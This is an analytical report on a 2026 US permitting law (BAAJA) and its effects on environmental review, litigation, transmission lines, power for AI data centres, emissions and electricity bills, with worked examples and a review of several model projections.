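The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, found that the 1,276 environmental impact statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years from notice of intent to final decision, with a median of 3.5. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to the House from a group of legal scholars, reports that the median had fallen to 2.2 years by 2024, 28% lower than in 2020. The scholars conclude that recent reforms are working and that further cuts would save little time. They may be right, but an agency under pressure can do months of work before it publishes its notice of intent, and these figures leave that time out. Some of the improvement could come from agencies doing more of the work before the notice.

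Review times don't measure the effect of lawsuits. A July 2025 Resources for the Future study of solar and wind projects found that most of those challenged in court overcame their lawsuits. This weakens the idea that litigation routinely stops renewable energy projects, but it doesn't rule out serious delay, since a project can win in court and still lose its buyer or miss its construction season.

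The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research centre that favours faster building, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the case. The institute concludes that the suits mostly delay projects that turn out to be lawful. Opponents of BAAJA can reply that, by the same count, agencies broke the law in about one case in five.

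The figures don't fully support either reading. Appeals courts hear only the cases that someone thought worth appealing, so the 80% doesn't apply to all suits, many of which end earlier or settle. Many of the cases also concerned the management of forests and other public land. The 4.2 years measures how long the dispute lasted, and the developer was free to build during that time unless a judge had issued an injunction or cancelled the permit.

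Projects that are challenged in court might well have been slow without the lawsuits. Opponents tend to sue over long pipelines, transmission lines through wild country and projects that many local people dislike. Such projects need more permits, involve more landowners and often face a hostile state government. If researchers compare them with uncontroversial solar farms on flat private land, they will blame the courts for delays that come from the projects themselves.

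On the other hand, comparing projects with and without lawsuits misses part of the effect of litigation. An agency that expects a lawsuit writes a longer review to protect itself, even for projects that nobody ends up challenging, so both groups are affected. This indirect effect may be larger than the direct one, but the available counts can't measure it. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so a better study could compare similar projects that drew strict judges with others that drew lenient ones. To measure the indirect effect, researchers could compare how long agencies took over similar reviews before and after December 2026.

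### One power line, before and after the law

Suppose a developer wants to build a long power line across federal land to serve a growing group of data centres. A federal agency approves it in month 0 after a full environmental impact statement. Construction starts in month 6 and takes 30 months, so without a lawsuit the line opens in month 36.

Under the old law, a local group sues in month 10, arguing that the agency didn't study wildfire risk properly. The judge agrees in month 24 and cancels the permit, when 18 months of construction are finished. The agency spends a year correcting the review and approves the line again in month 36. The remaining construction takes 12 months, so the line opens in month 48. If the judge had also stopped construction when the group sued, only four months of work would have been finished. The other 26 months would have followed the second approval, and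 the line would have opened in month 62.

Under the new law, the group must have commented on wildfire during the review and must sue by month 5. Its case goes straight to an appeals court, which rules for the group in month 20 and sends the review back to the agency. Construction continues during both the lawsuit and the corrections, which the agency finishes in month 32.

| What happens in court | Opening month, old law | Opening month, new law |
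|---|---|---|
| Nobody sues | 36 | 36 |
| The agency wins, with no injunction | 36 | 36 |
| The court finds a flaw but leaves the permit alone | 36 | 36 |
| The court finds a flaw and cancels the permit | 48 | 36 |
| The court stops work at once, then cancels the permit | 62 | 36 |

The law therefore saves time only in the cases that go worst for the developer, where it saves 12 or 26 months. The average saving depends on how often judges used the strong remedies. Bookbinder says judges had become far more reluctant to use them, especially since *Seven County*, because they expected the agency to reach the same decision after more work. If that is right, the law will speed up fewer projects than its supporters hope.

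This result could change if lenders release no money until the courts have finished. Under the old law, a trial and an appeal might last until month 42 even if the agency won both, and the line would open in month 72. Under the new law, a single appeals court case might end in month 20, and the line would open in month 50. Lenders might not wait even that long once they know that a NEPA case can't cancel the permit. The law could therefore speed up projects that would have won in court anyway, which is probably the best argument for it on grounds of speed.

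The drawback in this example is that the corrected wildfire study arrives in month 32, when the builders have done 26 of their 30 months of work. The study may recommend a safer route, but most of the towers will already be standing on the old one.

### The objections and the replies

Environmental groups object most to the loss of remedies. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (2026), Sambhav Sankar of the environmental law group Earthjustice argues that without remedies NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, particularly against officials who act in bad faith. Bookbinder argues that an agency has little reason to write a good review if it knows a poor one can't endanger the project, and that a two-page impact statement for a coal plant might never reach a court.

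Supporters answer that agencies will still need the analysis. The fullest reply is a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter, which a climate group that backed the bill commissioned and published with C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026). The firm points out that BAAJA mostly doesn't change what courts can do under other permitting laws, so an agency that has to defend a permit under one of them will want a solid environmental study to support it. This is a reasonable answer where another law covers the harm in question. But NEPA has often been the only law that made an agency look at a particular harm, such as wildfire risk or noise, and the objection still holds in those cases.

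Seventeen state attorneys general wrote to the Senate on 9 November with concerns about water, NEPA and project certainty. They feared that future administrations would have to keep unlawful permits that no court had examined. Arnold & Porter's lawyers reply that section 1401 exempts action taken under "any applicable law or regulation", which they read as covering new pollution rules that apply to everyone. But Bookbinder thinks the section makes a permit holder practically immune to changes in federal law, because an agency that acted and then failed to prove that an exception applied could owe billions of dollars. The revised text weakens the strongest version of this fear, because it lets agencies act to prevent harm to health or the environment and requires proof of bad faith before a developer can collect additional damages. A cautious official might still leave a doubtful permit alone,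 however a court would rule.

On water, Arnold & Porter's lawyers accept that the higher standard of proof is "likely meaningful" but say states can meet it. They note that state standards include the uses a river is supposed to support, so a state could still object to damage that isn't pollution in the narrow sense. A state with good data on its rivers can probably still refuse a bad project, though one with a small environmental agency will find it harder.

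Friends of the Earth's *BAAJA’s path from a far-right think tank to Congress* (2026) accuses the bill of silencing tribes by shortening consultation, changing which sacred or historic places receive close scrutiny, and limiting access to the courts. The complaint about the courts is well founded, but the one about consultation is less certain, because Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, reports that the revision dropped most of the procedural changes that would have hurt tribal and state preservation officers.

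The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's case against the Dakota Access oil pipeline shows what tribes could win under the old rules. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Army Corps should have written a full impact statement on the pipeline's crossing under a lake that supplies the tribe's water. The judge cancelled the permission for the crossing and ordered the pipeline to shut down. An appeals court upheld the cancellation but not the shutdown, so the oil kept flowing. The tribe still had a ruling that the pipeline had no valid permission to be there. Under BAAJA, a NEPA suit couldn't win such a ruling.

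Supporters offer little in reply. Arnold & Porter's memo doesn't cover historic preservation or endangered species. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) emphasises that BAAJA makes consultation a statutory requirement, and the bill also has a section on grants for tribal preservation officers. A tribe may gain a better-funded office and a firmer right to be consulted, but it loses most of its power to act against an agency that consults it and then approves the project despite its objections.

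Some critics object to the law mainly because they see it as a favour to data centres, and the legal scholars list this first among their twelve complaints. Supporters have sometimes replied that the law won't help data centres at all. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) calls that untrue, but also rejects the idea that the law is an unqualified gift to them. Most data centres never go through NEPA review, so the law will help them mainly by speeding up approval of the gas pipelines and power lines that serve them, and by making it easier to build on federal land.

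In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (2026), the law professor Steve Vladeck welcomed the changes to power line planning but objected that the bill had reached the Senate floor without a hearing or a committee report, even though it limited the courts and strengthened the executive. Supporters could point to years of negotiation over earlier bills. That reply is fair for the NEPA provisions, many of which the House had already passed in the SPEED Act, but less convincing for a compensation scheme that the Senate was still rewriting in November.

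### What can still go wrong

Agencies may not have enough staff to meet tighter deadlines on current projects while also rewriting their NEPA procedures, which they must finish by 1 June 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) warns that Congress has to authorise and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. Requiring the head of an agency to stay within 25 miles of the office won't add specialists such as hydrologists. An office that can't do the work in time could approve a thin review, which courts are now fairly unlikely to overturn. It could also declare applications incomplete, which would start the clock later and make official review times look shorter, even though developers would wait as long as before.

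States and counties can still block projects. BAAJA doesn't change the zoning and building permits that most data centres need, and a state can refuse to let a pipeline cross land it owns, as New Mexico did with the pipeline for Oracle's campus. Local people who have lost a way to fight a project in federal court may focus more on county commissions and state utility regulators. A developer could then get federal approval sooner without finishing the project any earlier.

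The law will also cause new lawsuits. Courts will have to decide what "direct harm" means, if the term still applies as it did in the September text, which "other considerations" can outweigh a historic place, and what counts as a bad-faith denial. Bookbinder doubts that the penalties on agency officials are constitutional. Developers have new grounds to sue over missed deadlines, changed permits and refusals. Opponents will probably rely more on wildlife and land management laws, under which judges can still cancel a permit. Opponents also have a reason to raise every issue they can in their comments, since they may lose the right to sue over anything they leave out, and agencies will have to read and answer all of it.

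Sending cases straight to appeals courts removes one stage, but lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* said this won't necessarily bring faster results. The new requirement that challengers must have commented on a project also doesn't apply if the comment period ended before the law took effect, so courts will apply two sets of rules on who may sue for the next few years.

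## Building power plants and transmission lines for AI

A developer that can't get enough electricity from the grid soon can build a power plant on its own site, pay for one elsewhere, wait for new transmission lines, or agree to use less power when demand is highest.

### The choices for a large data centre

A 1 GW data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity, so paying $10 more per MWh costs its owner about $88 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of building the site, which Epoch AI estimates at $44 billion. Developers will therefore pay much more for power they can get sooner.

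Most of the plant costs below come from the investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (June 2025), which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. Lazard's figures leave out subsidies and the cost of new power lines. The times are approximate and assume no unusual local opposition.

| Option | Time to power | Cost per MWh | CO₂ from the plant, tonnes per MWh | Main limit |
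|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas on site | Months with rented turbines, three to five years with new large ones | $48–109 for an efficient plant, more with backup units | 0.35–0.6 | Turbines, pipelines, air permits |
| Solar with batteries | Two to four years | $50–131 | None | Land, and long cloudy or winter spells |
| Restarted reactor | Three to five years | Roughly $110 | None | Only a few closed reactors are fit to restart |
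| New reactor | 2030 or later | $141–220 | None | Cost overruns and delay |
| Geothermal | Three to five years | $66–109 | Almost none | Few developers, and the best rock is in the West |
| New transmission line | About ten years | Several million dollars a mile, plus the power | Depends on the plants it connects | Approval from every state on the route |
| Cutting demand at peaks | Often years sooner than a full connection | Idle chips, or batteries | Little, unless diesel generators fill the gap | Long peaks, and customers' willingness |

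Gas is the quickest choice for a company that can get turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024 after 122 days of work, and ran much of it on mobile gas turbines. Permanent plants take longer. According to the American Clean Power Association's *The Cost of No New Clean Power in PJM* (2026), a new gas plant in the PJM grid region typically needs five to seven years for permits and construction, while a large customer can connect to the grid in one or two. The association represents wind, solar and battery companies, and its connection time is far shorter than the waits utilities quote for the largest sites. An off-grid site needs spare turbines in case one fails. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a fully used 1 GW site would emit about 3.5 million tonnes a year.

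Lazard's range for solar with batteries covers plants that shift some power into the evening but can't run a data centre all night. The energy think tank Ember estimated in June 2025 that a solar and battery system in Las Vegas could provide 97% of a constant supply for $104 per MWh. Ember used world average equipment prices, but American buyers also pay tariffs. The site would need another source, probably gas, for the remaining 3%. It would also need at least 4 GW of panels for each gigawatt of steady demand, or 24,000 acres at six acres per megawatt. Federal tax credits no longer help much, because a solar farm that starts construction after 4 July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify.

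Technology companies have bought power from existing reactors too. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Such a deal adds no electricity, so other customers must get theirs from other plants, often gas ones. Restarting a closed reactor does add electricity. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of an 835 MW unit at Three Mile Island, which its owner then planned to restart in 2027. The newest large reactors in the United States, a pair at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than $35 billion for 2.2 GW. Developers of smaller reactors hope to avoid such delays and costs, but they have not yet shown that they can.

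Newer geothermal companies drill into hot rock, crack it, and circulate water through the cracks, so they don't need a natural hot spring. Fervo Energy broke ground on a plant in Utah in 2023 and planned to deliver 100 MW in 2026 and 500 MW by 2028. If it succeeds, geothermal would offer clean power at all hours for much less than new nuclear, though costs can't be predicted elsewhere from one plant alone.

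### How BAAJA changes the planning and permitting of power lines

An interstate gas pipeline needs one main approval, from FERC, while a high-voltage line needs one from every state it crosses. The SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico towards Arizona and California, went through nearly two decades of permitting and lawsuits first (St. John 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues 2026) reports that federal reviews also take longer for transmission lines, with a median of 34 months for an impact statement, compared with 15 for pipelines. The comparison uses only 53 lines and 35 pipelines, and longer lines tend to have longer reviews, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

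Since 2005 FERC has had some power to approve a line that a state is holding up, called backstop siting. Courts narrowed that power, and it covered only corridors that the Energy Department had designated as nationally important. Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026) explains that BAAJA extends it beyond those corridors. Developers can now turn to FERC if a state has neither approved nor rejected their line after a year, according to St. John. DiGangi's *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (2026) reported that under the September text, FERC could issue the permit if the line was in the public interest. That text also ended the federal right of first refusal, which had let the local utility claim a new line before any competitor could bid on it.

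BAAJA also requires regional grid operators to combine their studies of connection requests from new power plants with their long-term planning for lines, and to repeat the combined process at least every two years. Operators have usually done the two separately. If ten wind and solar farms want to connect in the same district, the operator may ask the first few to pay for small upgrades and discover later that one larger line would have served all ten more cheaply. BAAJA also writes into law much of Order 1920, a 2024 FERC rule on long-term planning within regions.

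Lines between regions had no comparable requirement. The new law makes grid planners study them and lets the Energy Department designate congested areas for public financing, according to *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* (Lala, 2026), written for the Center for Public Enterprise, a nonprofit that supports public investment. Josh Harder, one of the bill's backers in the House, thought the rules on sharing the cost of lines were probably its most important part, according to *BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026). Regions often agree that a line would be useful and then argue for years about who should pay.

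Rewiring existing lines is the fastest way to add capacity, since the towers and the route are already there. St. John cites a 2024 study by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which found that widely replacing old cables with advanced ones could quadruple the growth rate of grid capacity by 2035. That is an estimate of what is possible, and utilities still have to decide to do the work, even with BAAJA's new exclusion for it.

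Most of these changes can't take effect until FERC writes new rules. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main open question is the order in which the commission will take up its new work. *New Nationwide Analysis*, by C2ES, a climate group that supported the law, estimates that starting the reforms in 2030 would deliver only about 40% of their benefits by 2035. That estimate concerns delay in Congress, but slow rule-writing would have much the same effect.

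### What the models project

King and colleagues at Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled the bill as first introduced on 30 September, using a version of the federal government's model of the American energy system. They estimated the bill's effect by comparing results with and without it under several assumptions about the future. They included its measures on power lines, gas pipelines and grid connections, and its ban on charging other customers for costs that data centres cause.

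The bill would add a projected 17 to 249 GW of clean capacity by 2040. The range is wide because the bill removes obstacles to building, but whether a project is worth building also depends on the cost of competing power. Suppose a wind farm can produce power for $40 per MWh, and delivering it costs $20 without the bill and $10 with it. The bill then lowers the total cost from $60 to $50. If gas power costs $55, the wind farm is built only with the bill. If gas power costs $45, it isn't built either way, and at $65 it is built even without the bill.

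Rhodium's most favourable case for clean power combines expensive gas with cheap renewables, so many projects become worthwhile once they can connect to the grid. The least favourable case combines cheap gas, expensive renewables, faster economic growth and more gas export terminals. The range reflects different assumptions about the future rather than a margin of error around a best guess. In Heatmap News' *New Modeling Finds Permitting Bill Would Likely Cut Emissions* (2026), Ben King says the results show a direction more than a precise amount.

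The projected saving for households varies much less, from $50 to $78 a year in 2040. A second Rhodium study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why. It projects savings of $41 to $66 in 2035, or 2 to 3% of the average bill. The transmission measures alone would save $13 to $48. Much of the rest probably comes from making data centres pay for the grid costs they cause, which helps households whatever the price of gas. That part of the saving shifts costs from other customers to data centres and doesn't make electricity cheaper to supply.

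Rhodium also expects exports of liquefied natural gas to be 8 to 15% higher with the bill, on top of large growth already under way. Economy-wide emissions would still be 5 to 148 million tonnes lower in 2040. If gas is cheap, the reduction would be at the low end of that range, and the bill would make almost no difference to the climate.

Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, published on 29 October, uses ReEDS, a model that divides the American power system into 90 regions and calculates the cheapest way to supply them. In the central case, the grid has 30% more transmission capacity by 2041 than it would without the act, and the capacity between regions more than doubles. The annual cost of running the power system falls by 3.5 to 7%, which saves more than $350 billion in present value through 2050. The power sector emits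 about 1.8 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide through 2041. ReEDS covers only the power sector, so these figures don't reflect any extra gas exports.

Both groups assumed that the law would make lines faster or cheaper to build, then calculated the effects. Neither tested whether it will speed up construction. If states keep blocking lines, or FERC takes years over its rules, the benefits will be smaller. Both groups also left out any harm to water, wildlife or health, and most of the changes to environmental law, including the limits on lawsuits.

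NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) raises two other objections to the models. NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, argues that they leave out tariffs and the administration's obstruction of wind projects, or assume that these problems will end. It also argues that they credit BAAJA with benefits that Order 1920 would have brought anyway. In NRDC's low case, BAAJA cuts power sector emissions by 54 million tonnes in 2038, and Order 1920 cuts another 39 million. The second objection is a good one, although the order is worth less than a law because a later commission can weaken it.

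NRDC's high case, in which emissions are 165 million tonnes higher in 2050, is much weaker evidence. It assumes cheaper gas, more data centres and continued obstruction of renewables, and NRDC accepts that BAAJA may not be fully responsible for these conditions. NRDC didn't run the same case without the law, so the result doesn't show how much the law itself would add to emissions.

### Using less power at the peak

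In *Rethinking Load Growth* (February 2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the existing power system could serve if the new customers used less electricity in the few hours of the year when demand peaks. They used hourly records from 22 grid areas, which cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they increased a constant new load until keeping total demand below the old peak would require cutting the new load's electricity use by a set share.

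If the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, the system could supply 76 GW of new demand. At 0.5% it could supply 98 GW, and at 1%, 126 GW. At the 0.25% level, the cuts would last 1.7 hours on average, and the new customers would keep at least half their power during most of the hours with cuts.

A simplified example shows how a little curtailment can let a grid serve large new loads. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and existing demand peaks at exactly that level. Demand exceeds 95 GW for only 40 hours a year, and averages 97 GW during those hours. New data centres then add a constant 5 GW of demand.

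Without flexibility, the grid needs 100 + 5 = 105 GW, so somebody must build 5 GW of plants, plus reserves. With flexibility, the data centres run normally for 8,720 hours. In the other 40 they can use an average of 100 − 97 = 3 GW, so they give up 2 GW:

electricity given up = 40 hours × 2 GW = 80 GWh,

normal annual use = 8,760 hours × 5 GW = 43,800 GWh,

share given up = 80 / 43,800 ≈ 0.18%.

The data centres lose less than 0.2% of their electricity, and the grid needs 5 GW less new capacity. In the worst hour, however, the data centres must switch off completely or run on their own batteries or generators.

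Leaving a data center idle for short periods costs its owner much less than opening it late. If the computing hardware in a 1 GW site costs $30 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, and lasts five years, then leaving it idle 0.18% of the time wastes about $11 million a year, while opening a year late wastes billions. The tradeoff is worse for a company that has promised its customers uninterrupted service, though it can install batteries on site.

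The Duke study measures whether there is enough generation overall, not whether a particular line or substation can carry the power. Limits on local wires often delay large customers. A December 2025 study by the software firms Camus Energy and encoord with researchers at Princeton did include local lines, for six possible data centre sites in PJM. It found that sites with flexible connections and their own backup resources could open three to five years sooner. Camus sells software for managing such connections, so it has an interest in the result.

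Companies have also begun to test whether AI computing can use less power on request. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours during high demand, while keeping the more urgent jobs running. That August, Google signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to reduce machine learning work at peak times. These efforts are small compared with the 76 GW. Texas has gone further, and since 2025 its law has required new customers of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

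### Gas lock-in, air pollution and water

Critics of the build-out worry that plants built in a hurry for AI will burn gas for decades. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) reports that developers have proposed about 90 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres. If all of these plants were built and ran at 60% of capacity, emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they would emit around 190 million tonnes a year, more than the largest annual cut Rhodium projects from BAAJA. Developers will probably build far less than 90 GW, since very little of the planned on-site supply is running yet, but even a third of it would offset a good part of BAAJA's projected emissions cut.

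Evergreen Action, a climate group that backed the law, replies that a shortage of power lines drives developers to gas. It says a power line can take up to 17 years to permit, while a pipeline can take under three. Evergreen estimates that the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year, but only about 300 were added in 2024, or fewer than 900 by C2ES's count. ACORE, a renewable energy trade group, reports in *Scaling Energy Infrastructure* (2025) that wind, solar and storage make up over 90% of the projects waiting for those lines. In modelling by C2ES and the research firm Greenline Insights, the reforms reduce gas's share of American electricity generation in 2035 from 44% to 36%.

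This reply is persuasive for the 2030s but weaker for the next few years. Even a line that FERC approves quickly takes years to build, and a company that needs power in 2028 will buy gas turbines if it can. Once it has paid for them, it has little reason to stop using them when a line arrives. BAAJA also makes pipelines easier to build. NRDC's president, Manish Bapna, supports the transmission measures but has warned that new wires carrying fossil power would make the climate crisis worse. The effect on emissions depends heavily on which projects the administration approves. Senator Whitehouse wanted the law to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has not been keen to support (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

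Burning gas on site also pollutes the air nearby. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of xAI's Memphis site, counted 35 turbines there in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. None had an air permit; local officials had treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one. The county permitted 15 of them that July. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analysed satellite data for *Time* magazine and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, were 79% higher around the site than before xAI arrived.

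The city of Memphis had commissioned tests in June that found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the tests took place on only two days and didn't measure ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight. The satellite figure describes peaks and doesn't measure what people breathe at ground level. Together, the two sets of measurements justify requiring permanent monitors near any such site and a permit before the turbines start. Catalytic filters can remove most nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust, so a regulator can protect the neighbours by requiring filters instead of banning on-site gas.

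Data centres' water use is a small problem nationally but a serious one in some places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is roughly 48 million gallons a day, compared with the 39 billion or so that public water systems supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, however, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the town's water. Closed cooling systems need much less water but usually more electricity. The power plants that served American data centres used about 211 billion gallons in 2023. Wind and solar farms need hardly any water, so changing the power supply can save more water than changing the cooling.

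### Britain's AI growth zones

In January 2025 the British government announced AI growth zones, where data centre projects would get help with planning permission and grid connections, and named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. It later asked applicants to show that a site could have at least 500 MW of power by 2030. By January 2026 there were five zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland. The government also promised cheaper electricity from 2027 for data centres in some areas with plenty of generation, with a discount of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland.

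The early results are mostly promises of investment. The programme also attracted speculative applications, or at least failed to keep them out. The energy regulator, Ofgem, reported that the queue of large customers waiting to connect to the grid grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, well over twice Great Britain's peak demand. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a project partly planned for the growth zone in north-east England, citing energy costs and regulation. Faster planning decisions don't change the price of British industrial electricity, which is among the highest in the developed world.

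## Deciding who pays for the electricity and the grid

Utilities recover the cost of power plants and lines from their customers, through prices that regulators approve. The regulator sets how much a utility may collect each year to cover running costs, taxes, the gradual repayment of past investment and a return for investors. It then divides the total among households, shops, factories and other groups, a step called cost allocation. A large data centre changes both the total and how it is divided, so it can raise or lower other customers' bills.

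### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Shared transmission charges are one way bills go up. PJM, the eastern grid operator, spreads half the cost of its largest new lines across its whole region in proportion to demand. A line built mainly for data centres in Virginia therefore adds to bills in Maryland. The advocate for Maryland's ratepayers has complained to FERC that they are paying for lines that don't benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

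Capacity prices are harder to see on a bill. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. An auction sets the price, which is usually the same for old and new plants. Suppose existing customers need 100 GW at $100 per megawatt per day. Data centres add 3 GW, supply is tight, and the price rises to $250. Existing customers now pay two and a half times as much for the same 100 GW, and most of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that were already running. The data centres pay the same price as everybody else, so they appear to cover their own costs.

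Bills also rise if a utility builds a substation and a power plant for a customer who never comes or who leaves early. The utility still has to recover the cost, called a stranded cost, from its remaining customers.

But much of a utility's cost is fixed, and a new customer helps to pay it. Data centres do this well because they use power steadily. Their average demand is typically 80 to 90% of their peak, compared with 30 to 40% for a household, so they buy far more electricity for each megawatt of the utility's capacity. Other customers gain if the new customer pays more than the extra cost of serving it, and lose if it pays less. That extra cost is small where the grid has spare capacity and large where it needs a new power plant.

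### The evidence on prices

*Beyond the Headlines*, by Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy E3, applies this test to a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in Virginia. It compares the cost of serving the site with what the site would pay under GS-5, the utility Dominion's new prices and terms for large customers. It assumes that the grid has no spare capacity, so serving the site requires new plants and lines. Over the life of the assets, the site would pay $836 million and cost $799 million to serve, leaving $37 million towards other customers' costs. With cheaper sources of power, the benefit rises to $166 million, and with more expensive ones it becomes a loss of $92 million.

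CloudHQ, a data centre developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The method is reasonable, but costs only 5% higher would eliminate the benefit. Bertolacini and colleagues also leave out the recent swings in PJM's capacity prices and concentrate on what one site pays rather than the combined effect of many sites on the market.

E3 had already modelled the wider question for Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), with less favourable results. In its December 2024 report on data centres, JLARC found that existing rates divided costs fairly. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. Even if each data centre covers the cost of its own service, their combined demand can raise electricity prices for everyone.

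PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, measured data centres' effect on capacity prices by recalculating auctions without their demand. Across the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, it attributed $23.1 billion to data centres, or 49% of the $47.2 billion total. Much of the data centres' demand was forecast rather than already connected, so customers were partly paying for data centres that might never open.

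The monitor's calculation keeps the supply of power plants the same in both cases. Over a longer period, fewer data centres would also have meant fewer new plants and more retirements, which would narrow the gap. PJM's slow connection queue also contributed to tight supply. The calculation is still the strongest evidence that data centres have already raised bills, because the auction's rules link price to demand unusually directly.

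Nationally, by contrast, states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, according to *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle. Demand growth of 10% went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) lower, after allowing for inflation.

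This supports the idea of spreading fixed costs, but it may not hold for the next few years. Companies choose states with cheap power and spare capacity, so low prices may have attracted the demand. A state's average price can also fall because big customers on low rates buy a larger share of the electricity, even if households' rates don't change. Most of the period also came before PJM's capacity prices jumped in 2025. Modellers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities projected in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise the average cost of generating American electricity by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

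The two sets of findings are compatible because demand lowered prices where the power system had spare capacity and raises them where it has none. Developers are now trying to build a great deal in places without spare capacity.

### A $1 billion upgrade on a monthly bill

Take a utility the size of Dominion's in Virginia, which sold 100.2 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2025, and suppose it spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a new 1 GW data centre. The equipment lasts 40 years, investors earn 7% on the money not yet repaid, and taxes and maintenance cost $25 million a year. In the first year the utility must collect

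$25 million repayment + $70 million return + $25 million taxes and maintenance = $120 million.

If the data centre runs at 85% of its maximum, it buys about 7.4 million MWh a year. Total sales rise to 107.6 million MWh. Spreading the cost of the upgrade equally over every unit sold adds about $1.11 per MWh, so a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $1.11 more. The data centre pays only $8 million of the $120 million.

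| Who pays for the upgrade | Added to the household's monthly bill |
|---|---|
| All customers, and the data centre opens | $1.11 |
| All customers, and the data centre never opens | $1.20 |
| The data centre alone | $0 |
| The data centre alone, but it leaves after 14 years | $0, then about $0.95 |

The last row uses 14 years, the length of a GS-5 contract. At that point the utility still has $650 million of its investment to recover, and its other customers pay that amount unless a new customer takes over the connection.

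These figures cover only the new equipment. If the data centre also pays $10 per MWh towards existing plants and lines, and the regulator passes the money on, the household saves 74 cents a month. Overall, its monthly bill then rises by 37 cents under the sharing rule, or falls by 74 cents if the data centre pays for the whole upgrade.

These sums are small because Dominion is large. At a utility a tenth of its size, a $1 billion upgrade for a data centre that never opened would cost the same household about $12 a month. If the data centre did open and covered the upgrade itself, it would pay about $16 per MWh for the upgrade alone. That would be a serious charge for most factories, but $1 billion is only about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of what a site this size costs.

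### Separate rates, minimum payments and collateral

Eighteen states now have a separate electricity rate class for data centres, according to Latitude Media, typically for loads of 50 MW or more. A separate class lets the regulator see what it costs to serve these customers and charge them for it. The usual terms include a minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the power, a long contract, an exit fee, and collateral, meaning cash or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer doesn't pay.

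These terms make the most difference when a project fails. If the 100 MW site in E3's study never opened, other customers would lose $57 million under GS-5, compared with $415 million under Dominion's old terms. Bertolacini and colleagues call this an extreme case, since the utility could probably find another use for the capacity. But the $57 million figure assumes the utility collects an exit fee worth 14 years of minimum payments. The collateral for a company with a good credit rating covers only most of its first year's bills. If the customer is a subsidiary with few assets and goes bankrupt, the utility may not recover the rest of the fee, so regulators should ask for a guarantee from the parent company.

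Minimum payments also discourage speculative requests for connections. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the other 17 GW may have moved to other states, but a utility that plans for 13 GW will build less unneeded infrastructure than one that plans for 30 GW.

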